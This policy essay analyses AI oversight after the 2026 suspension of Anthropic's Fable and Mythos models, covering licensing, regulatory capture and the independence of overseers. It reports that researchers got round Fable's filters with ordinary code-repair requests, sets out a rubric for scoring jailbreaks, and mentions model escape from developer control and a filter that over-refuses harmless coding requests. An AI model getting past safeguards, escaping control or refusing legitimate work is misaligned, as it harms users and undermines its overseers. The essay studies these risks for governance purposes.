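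For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the largest European fine would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 26 minutes of revenue. Whether either fine deters the company depends on what it gains by cutting corners and how likely it is to be caught. If launching early is worth $50 million and regulators catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter. Europe could impose a fine that large, but California would need to prove more than 200 violations.

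### How Washington stopped a model without a licensing law

In June 2026, the United States blocked a dangerous model although it had no law for doing so. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House began preparing an executive order. Officials postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because they feared the order would hurt American competitiveness, and they cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

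Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It provides for a classified set of tests of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then volunteer these models for government review. One clause rules out reading the testing scheme as authority for compulsory licensing. Another preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

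Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5, which was for the general public and had strong filters against misuse, and Mythos 5, which had fewer filters and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had got round Fable's filters. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

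According to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes on 12 June to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm. It banned access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

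Officials acted because they believed that the bypass gave users access to dangerous parts of Mythos, which they considered more capable than any other model on the market. One told Axios that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences before anything that powerful spread widely. Officials also had less confidence in Anthropic by then. Weeks earlier, the White House had found that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without being threatened.

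The two sides also disagree about Amazon's warning. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix it. Anthropic also says it told the government about the launch beforehand and received explicit approval.

The technical evidence that has come out since favours Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from China, found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, but it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, and she also thought the government's response was disproportionate.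 She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

A government that gets urgent warnings from six companies in one night has a reasonable case for pausing a model first and checking afterwards. Giving the developer no written reasons and no date for a decision is harder to defend. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned the next day.

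The government next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued that the supposedly voluntary scheme had become compulsory licensing. His essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views. His main complaint was that nobody knew how to get a licence, including the officials who issued them. He predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. He also thought that the government's security concerns were legitimate and that some of its allies had spent a year playing them down.

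The executive order did not set a standard for when a model is safe enough to release. Its classified threshold determines only which models the government wants to see. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, as Hassabis would, but not the passing score, because companies can't work toward a standard they don't know.

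Anthropic has proposed part of a standard, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could somebody else find it?

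Amazon's technique seems to have been mostly asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. On Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do the same, so the technique would score low on the first question. It would probably score high on ease and discovery, because the request was so ordinary. The verdict would depend on how much weight each question gets, and a company that wants to keep selling its model should not set the weights. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If so, no model could stay on sale under a rule that allowed none.

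### What the American proposals would allow

On 10 June, two days before the government shut down his company's models, Amodei published his plan for an agency with the power to block a release. Anthropic's accompanying framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). Fines would rise with a company's global revenue, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

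The comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration is useful for showing why the burden of proof matters. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it, so the manufacturer has to produce evidence of safety. In an ordinary lawsuit, the plaintiff has to prove danger. This difference matters a great deal when the evidence is weak, as it often is with AI. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, it stays off the market under the aviation rule but on sale under the lawsuit rule.

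Anthropic's November draft bill is closer to the lawsuit rule. According to Baker Botts, a model could be stopped only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent danger within 72 hours.

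The bill gives the government less power than Amodei's essay seems to. Its grounds for stopping a model do not include automated AI research, the fourth danger in the essay. The government would also have to prove its case, and other federal agencies could not suspend a model. Commerce would probably have struggled to prove its case in June if a judge had seen that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic has an interest in that outcome, but a judge would also have required the government to explain itself, which no one did then.

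American judges can issue a temporary order within hours in an emergency and hear the full argument later, but they would have to rule on technical evidence that specialists dispute. The bill's other weakness is the word "near-term". The July attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and a judge might treat it as an embarrassing break-in even though a safety researcher would see it as a warning about the next model.

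Altman's international forum would use access to models and markets as leverage. He patterned it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency can't punish anyone itself. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, and the council's permanent members can veto any response. A forum that controlled access to American models could act without the council. The threat of losing access would work well on a country that depends on those models but poorly on China, which makes its own.

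Congress has several bills to choose from, including the FRONTIER Act. According to CityNews, the leading proposals cover federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes furthest and would permanently ban superintelligence. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, and even with its new Democratic majorities, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

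### The case against a licensing agency

An aircraft has one main job, and engineers can describe what it means to do it safely. A general-purpose model can write a contract, teach algebra or look for flaws in a bank's software, and an agency can't weigh uses that nobody has thought of yet. The same skill often serves both attackers and defenders, as Moussouris argued about Fable, because a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Ball cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies benefit from general-purpose technologies only when many people use them.

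This is a strong argument against licensing every use of AI. It is weaker against a licence that covers only a few extreme dangers, as Amodei proposes, because an examiner can test whether a model helps design a pathogen without judging its use in algebra lessons. Cyberattacks are harder to handle, because blocking the skills they require also hinders defenders. Anthropic responded by selling a filtered version to everyone and a stronger version to vetted defenders, and an agency could license the two separately.

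The companies' main objection is delay. Ball explains that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period is six months, the 18 days Fable spent offline used up a tenth of it. He adds that developers learn how to make safeguards work by watching large numbers of real users, which they can't do while a model waits for approval. A deadline would limit the delay. For example, a model could go on sale after 30 days unless the agency gave written reasons for holding it back. The agency could also test a model during training, or approve a limited release first so that developers learn from real users before everyone has access.

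Ball's most serious worry is that if the government allows only a hundred companies to use the best models, those companies and the government will gain power over everyone else, and the public won't see how they use it. The June directive had a similar effect on the developers. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios. A published standard and a judge would each reduce this danger, though a president who controlled the agency could still make trouble for a company he disliked.

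A licensing system with clear rules could leave a developer freer than it was in June. Ball compares developers to cryptocurrency companies, many of which came to prefer predictable regulation after the Biden administration used its existing powers against them. The events of June suggest that the alternative to licensing is a government that improvises, rather than the free market that opponents sometimes compare it with.

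### Rivals in China

The most common objection to an American licence is that Chinese developers would not need one. If Washington holds back a model for three months and a Chinese company releases an equivalent in the second month, the public faces the danger anyway and the American company loses its customers. The Fable case gives this objection some support, because one of the weaker models that matched Fable on Amazon's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An attacker could therefore get elsewhere anything the suspension took away.

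The argument is much weaker when the American model is ahead. A block then keeps a new ability away from attackers until somebody else develops it, giving defenders time to repair their systems. The administration gave this reason for wanting to see anything at the level of Mythos. Releasing the model publicly may also help Chinese developers catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers.

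A licence would reduce the American lead far less if it delayed only releases than if it also stopped training. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and release three major models a year. A 30-day review before each release would delay sales by a month, but a developer could train its next model in the meantime. If the review also stopped training, it would delay development by 90 days a year, or about half the lead. Delaying releases would still slow research somewhat, because sales pay for it. Amodei's plan for licensing releases is therefore easier to defend against the China objection than his later call to slow development itself.

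China also regulates what its own companies release at home. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment is largely about political content, so it is no substitute for testing whether a model can help make weapons. Models that anyone can download are harder to control. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to offer such a model, but it could not remove copies from computers abroad. Anthropic (2026) therefore wants governments to invest in defences that work against an attack "wherever the capability originates".

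### Two kinds of mistake

Because tests are imperfect, an agency will sometimes approve a dangerous model and sometimes refuse a safe one. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models over a long period and 10 of them would each cause a catastrophe. The agency's tests catch 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flag a tenth of the 990 safe models, which makes 99 mistaken refusals. Each mistaken refusal delays a safe model and costs the developer and its customers $500 million. The table compares the total cost with and without the agency, excluding the agency's running costs.

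| Damage from one catastrophe | Total cost without the agency | Total cost with the agency |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $149.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $50.5 billion |

The agency is well worth its cost against the larger catastrophe but not against the smaller one, although it catches the same nine models in both cases. It breaks even when a catastrophe costs $5.5 billion. With better tests that wrongly flagged only 1% of safe models, the break-even point would fall to $550 million. So a government with crude tests should block models only for the worst dangers, and it can widen the grounds as its tests improve. The $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft would be too low for the crude tests but reasonable for the better ones.

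These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share of dangerous models. The totals also leave out deaths and rest on the assumption that a society can pay for a catastrophe and recover from it. Even a very small chance of a disaster that could kill millions would justify a long delay.

The two mistakes also differ in who notices them. Critics of medicine regulators have long said that officials are too cautious, because a harmful drug makes headlines while patients who would have benefited from a rejected one never learn what they missed. With frontier AI, an agency that responded mostly to complaints might instead approve too much. When Fable disappeared, hundreds of millions of people lost access on the same evening and a powerful company immediately published its objections, but a model that makes attacks easier may produce no identifiable victim for months.

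An agency can often reverse a mistaken refusal, as Commerce did after 18 days, but it cannot undo a mistaken approval once people have downloaded the model or used it to do harm. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence before a company publishes a model's weights than before it sells access, and to let an agency impose a short emergency pause on weaker evidence than a long ban would require. Under such a rule, the administration could still have suspended Fable based on Amazon's report, but it would have had to give its reasons and show within days that the model could do something its rivals could not.

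## Keeping the overseer independent of companies and politicians

Events involving Anthropic in 2026 show how both governments and companies could threaten an overseer's neutrality. In late February, after Anthropic refused some of the Defense Department's contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for foreign entities. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked these moves. A government that can punish a company like this could also pressure the officials who judge that company's models. Anthropic also helped fund a political group that spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections to promote candidates who favour stricter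 AI rules, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026). By helping to elect legislators, a company gains influence over the people who write the overseer's rules and set its budget.

### How companies capture an overseer

In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit through an exchange with politicians. Governments can give companies advantages they can't get by competing, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new rivals, and politicians want votes and campaign money in return. The few companies that benefit have a lot to gain, so they organise, while the many people who pay each lose too little to do the same.

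Suppose a looser safety threshold would save five developers $200 million each a year and cost 300 million people an average of $10 each in expected harm. The companies would gain $1 billion and the public would lose $3 billion, so the change would be bad overall. But each company would be willing to spend millions on lobbyists to get it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to oppose it for the sake of $10.

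Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were generally looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried freight over long distances, for which trucks could not yet compete. Frontier AI mostly fits the theory, since a few companies have a great deal at stake and the possible victims are scattered. But the companies disagree about regulation, which fits the theory less well. Anthropic wants a law, while Meta and Nvidia have questioned the need for one.

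Companies can capture an overseer without bribing anyone, and even without its officials noticing. An industry body such as SAFA would depend on its members' fees. Officials who hope to work for a developer later have a reason not to annoy it, and those who came from the industry may share its assumptions. An overseer can also depend on a company for information, as the FAA did on Boeing.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite noted in 1991 that a regulator and a company cooperate best when the same people meet year after year and the regulator can forgive small lapses. These conditions also make it easier for the company to capture the regulator. The usual protections, such as rotating officials or taking away their discretion, would reduce that danger but also destroy the cooperation. METR faces this dilemma at Anthropic, where its researchers need the staff's trust to learn anything.

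Ayres and Braithwaite's answer, which they called tripartism, was to give a public-interest group three rights: to see everything the regulator saw, to take part in its negotiations with the company, and to sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. If the regulator ignored a violation, the group could bring the case itself. They wanted groups to compete for the role so that a new group could replace a complacent one.

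The right to information would be the hardest to grant in AI, because unredacted safety records can contain attack methods as well as trade secrets. A public-interest group would need almost as much security as the developer, and its own funding. The group that spent the most in support of stricter AI rules in 2026 would not count as an outsider, because Amodei helped to fund it.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

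The amounts in the table overlap, because some of the individuals also gave to the groups.

| Spender | Amount | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, funded by Amodei and others | Over $63 million | Stricter AI rules | 10 of 17 candidates elected to Congress |
| Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others | At least $54 million | Light federal regulation | 41 of 48 candidates elected to Congress |
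| Elon Musk | $486 million | Electing Republicans | 2 of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million | Mainly electing Republicans | Republicans lost both houses |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | $50 million | Mainly electing Republicans | The same |

The figures for the two groups come from NDTV Profit. Musk's come from federal filings reported in The Straits Times' *Musk gave record $629 million to super PACs in US midterm elections* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. The other figures come from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (2026). Musk and the other Republican donors had many aims besides AI policy, so their totals overstate what the industry spent to influence AI rules.

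Leading the Future has the better record, but many of the candidates it supported were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Its most notable success was a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so even there the side that spent less won. In South Carolina, the anti-regulation network spent more than $4.1 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a strongly Republican state.

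These results don't support the idea that AI companies can buy Congress. But influence is hard to buy in elections because voters are paying attention, and two-thirds of them said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Stigler's theory applies better to decisions that few people notice, such as which benchmark defines a frontier model. Both groups also get most of their funding from technology money. Members of Congress can choose which side's donations to take, but people who distrust all the developers have no comparable fund.

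### How politicians capture an overseer

A politician can capture an overseer by choosing its leaders, firing them or cutting its budget. For most of the past century, Congress limited the president's power to fire leaders by creating independent commissions. Their members served fixed terms, and the president could fire them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body of this kind to license AI, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress.

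The Supreme Court has made it very hard to create a federal overseer that is independent of the president. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned the 1935 precedent that had protected her. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power remain accountable to him, and he to the people, only if he can remove them, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong".

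Roberts's argument has some force for AI. Officials might make decisions that affect everybody, and voters would have little influence over an official whom no elected politician could remove. But Roberts assumes that the danger is a disobedient official. Making officials removable provides no protection against a president who wants them to favour a friend or punish a critic.

The ruling almost certainly applies to any AI agency with real power. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in federal court as executive power. An agency that licensed frontier models would probably do all three. On the same day, the court protected governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency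 would lack.

The president could also influence a private body through the agency that supervises it. A supporter of a FINRA for AI, quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), lists a government agency able "to direct or veto" the body's actions among its key features. The SEC can use that power to correct FINRA when it is too lenient, but a president who controls a supervising agency could also use it to help a favoured company.

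Politicians can also weaken an overseer by cutting its budget and staff, which draws less attention than dismissals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is one of three agencies that must set up the classified tests in Trump's June order. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

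### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump has said little to suggest that he wants a neutral overseer. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He argues that slowing down would help Chinese companies and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term and, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), has no background in the technology industry. He has rejected calls for a pause and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". AFP adds that Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to the developers, also advises the president on AI.

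The force's other members include Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The FTC is the agency most likely to act if a company breaks its promises under the White House accord, but Ferguson now also belongs to a group whose job is to keep American AI ahead. Since June, the president has been able to fire him at will.

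The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role of the federal government, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the force's main contact in the department. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate AI investigations across the department and can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

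On 3 December members of the force met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, besides the dates for auditors and board committees, the companies agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September. But none of the dates CNA lists involves a government inspection, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the January board meetings.

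### A private standard-setter or a public authority

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, treats Trump's remark about guardrails as a warning. Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that since *Slaughter* every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He reviews the main proposals: Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a new cabinet department, Senate majority leader John Thune's plan for an office that could block releases, and a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official. Each would ultimately put someone the president can fire in charge.

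He also thinks the companies already have much of the necessary machinery. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies can't supply an outsider to check that they followed their own process, or a written standard to check against.

Gadinis would model the AI overseer on the body that writes international accounting standards. Professional accounting associations founded that body in London in 1973, and for 25 years it operated like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 its board members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to draw salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto board appointments, but has had no other power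 over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. An AI version would let governments influence who writes the rules without letting a president rewrite them.

The history is a good argument for separating the people who write standards from the companies that pay for them, but a weaker one for doing without a regulator. The accountants reformed because the SEC could refuse to recognise their work, and companies follow the standards because the law requires it. Private standard-setters have also given way to politicians. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress pressed the American accounting board to relax its rules on how banks valued troubled assets, and the board did so three weeks later.

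Gadinis also overstates how far the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and most of its duties for high-risk uses follow the pattern of EU product-safety law. His account of the American position is slightly too broad, because the Supreme Court ruled only on the FTC and left several questions open, including whether the president can directly fire officials appointed by the head of an agency.

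Tom Wheeler, a former communications regulator, warned in a 2023 commentary for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that the AI race was "happening without a referee". The following year, he and Blair Levin argued in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* that safety begins with an enforceable agreement on uniform standards, because without one some companies will cut corners and leave everyone else to bear the consequences. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) again argues that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest. Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly criticizes Trump's June order on the grounds that a voluntary scheme can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

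This is a problem for Gadinis. His standard would work on companies that want to look responsible, but a developer that refused the audit would be the one that most needed it. Wheeler shows why enforcement needs public authority, but not that this particular government would use that authority fairly.

Ramos objects that leaving oversight to companies would lack legitimacy. She thinks a body like the one Hassabis proposed would give companies too much influence over how it is run, financed and organised. She argues that companies that profit from AI should not alone decide how much risk society accepts, because their role is to produce things, while governments have the duty of care. If a government called for a slowdown, it would avoid the suspicion that companies were serving their own interests. She wants an independent institution with the talent and resources to monitor the market, but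 she doesn't explain how to keep it independent of a president who can fire its leaders.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, proposes a compromise in which licensed private auditors do the routine testing. A president could still influence them when a federal agency granted or reviewed their licences, but could not dismiss an auditor's director. The auditors would also give the public a third account in a dispute like the one over Fable, where people had to choose between secret government evidence and the company's defence.

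Wilf-Townsend wants this protection to keep enforcement strict as well as to protect the companies. He warns that a government that is hard on Anthropic now might later do it favours, particularly if a few national champions come to dominate AI. He accepts that auditors can be captured too, and that a badly designed private scheme could be worse than a good public agency. Since his plan would replace some political pressure with commercial pressure, it needs the rules for assigning and paying auditors that worked in Gujarat.

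### Six safeguards and their costs

No safeguard protects an overseer from both companies and politicians in every respect.

| Safeguard | Failure it helps to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Funding by levy | A company uses its contributions as a threat | Whoever sets the levy gains power |
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new president replaces everyone at once | Poor members stay for years |
| A majority of outside members | Companies outvote everyone else | Less technical knowledge on the board |
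| Published reasons | Arbitrary or biased rulings go unnoticed | Attack methods or trade secrets may leak |
| Appeal to courts | Officials punish a company for political reasons | Delay, and judges who lack expertise |
| A second overseer | One captured body decides alone | Duplicate tests and more mistaken refusals |

A levy protects an overseer from companies only if payment is compulsory. The reformed international accounting body asked companies for donations when it began raising money in 2001. Enron, asked for $500,000 over five years, wanted to know whether the gift would bring access to the trustees, according to an email that Senator Carl Levin released the following year. Since 2002, American public companies have had to pay an annual fee that supports both the audit board and the national accounting standards, so no company can bargain over its share. A levy offers less protection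 from politicians. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut off its funding, but in February 2025 the acting director whom Trump had installed requested no money.

Fixed terms used to limit how quickly a president could replace an agency's members. If seven members serve staggered seven-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a president does not appoint a majority until the fourth year. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss all seven on the first day. Slaughter's own term was meant to last until 2029, according to Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter* (2026). Fixed terms still make sense for private bodies, and for governments outside the United States whose courts allow them.

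The Congressional Research Service suggests alternatives that Congress could still use for agencies: Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members before the agency can act, or more than a simple majority for decisions. If an AI commission had five seats and needed four votes to act, a president who fired the two members from the other party would leave three, who could not act until the Senate approved another member.

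Requiring a minimum number of members for the agency to act protects companies from a hostile president better than it protects the public from an indifferent one. Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, which left it without enough members to decide cases for most of that year. If an AI agency were in the same position, no new model could go on sale under a law that required a licence first, but every model could under a law that allowed sales unless the agency objected.

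Outside members are useful if they are independent of the industry and have time to do the work, as on the reformed accounting board. An AI board would also need technical staff who answered to it, because part-time outside members who relied on the companies' briefings could hold a majority and still approve whatever the companies wanted.

Publishing the reasons for its rulings is the least burdensome safeguard for an overseer, and it helps against capture by both companies and politicians. After the Fable suspension, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what the government could do to a model it considered dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* makes the related point that the order lets the administration create winners and losers. An overseer could keep attack methods in a confidential annex and publish the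 rest. Publication can expose a bad ruling, but someone else has to overturn it.

Courts can do that, as Anthropic's case against the Defense Department showed, but they protect companies much better than they protect the public. A developer can sue when an agency blocks its model, but American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to act, and a member of the public usually has to show a personal injury to sue. Because companies can appeal strict rulings and the public can rarely challenge lenient ones, the overseer has a reason to be lenient. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to let public-interest groups sue would correct this, but American courts might not allow such suits without an injured plaintiff.

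A second overseer makes capture harder because companies or politicians have to win over both. If each has a 30% chance of being captured and the chances are independent, there is a 9% chance that both are captured. But a second overseer can also cause more safe models to be blocked. If each wrongly flags 10% of safe models and either can block a release, together they would block 19% of safe models, assuming their errors are independent. It would be better to let the second overseer test models and publish its findings, and to leave the decision to block with the first.

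Two overseers are independent of each other only if they answer to different people. Two agencies under one president don't, but a state regulator, the European Commission and UK AISI all answer to someone else. So does the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. Courts have upheld this arrangement because the office can investigate and report but can't enforce the law. Companies that want a single national rulebook are in effect asking Congress to remove some of the state overseers. The Justice Department's new task force also takes over from an earlier one that the administration created to challenge state AI laws in court.

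### Who appoints the referee for the public

The public wants more oversight than it has. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and CityNews reports that an overwhelming majority of Americans want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Neither finding shows whom people would trust with the job. City Journal, a magazine that favours self-regulation, cites an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans didn't know which party had the better plan for AI. That uncertainty is a reason not to let either party choose the overseer alone.

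The simplest way to choose the overseer's leaders is for the president to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them. Confirmation will be a stronger check from January, when Democrats take over the Senate while Trump remains president. But a president can avoid the Senate by leaving an acting official in place, as Trump has at the institute that runs the government's AI testing centre.

Congressional leaders from both parties could probably each choose part of the board of a private organisation that only wrote standards or published test results. But in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission, because the commission enforced the law. An agency or a court would therefore have to decide what to enforce, as in Gadinis's model.

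Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society to be represented and creators, users and other people affected by AI to have more say. Somebody would still have to choose which groups to include, and organisations with money and Washington offices would be the easiest to find. A commission could instead set qualifications and draw some public members by lot from those who met them, as courts choose jurors. Companies and presidents could not then predict whom they would have to please. But these members would start out knowing less than the people they were supposed to watch, so they would need good staff and access to the same records as the overseer.
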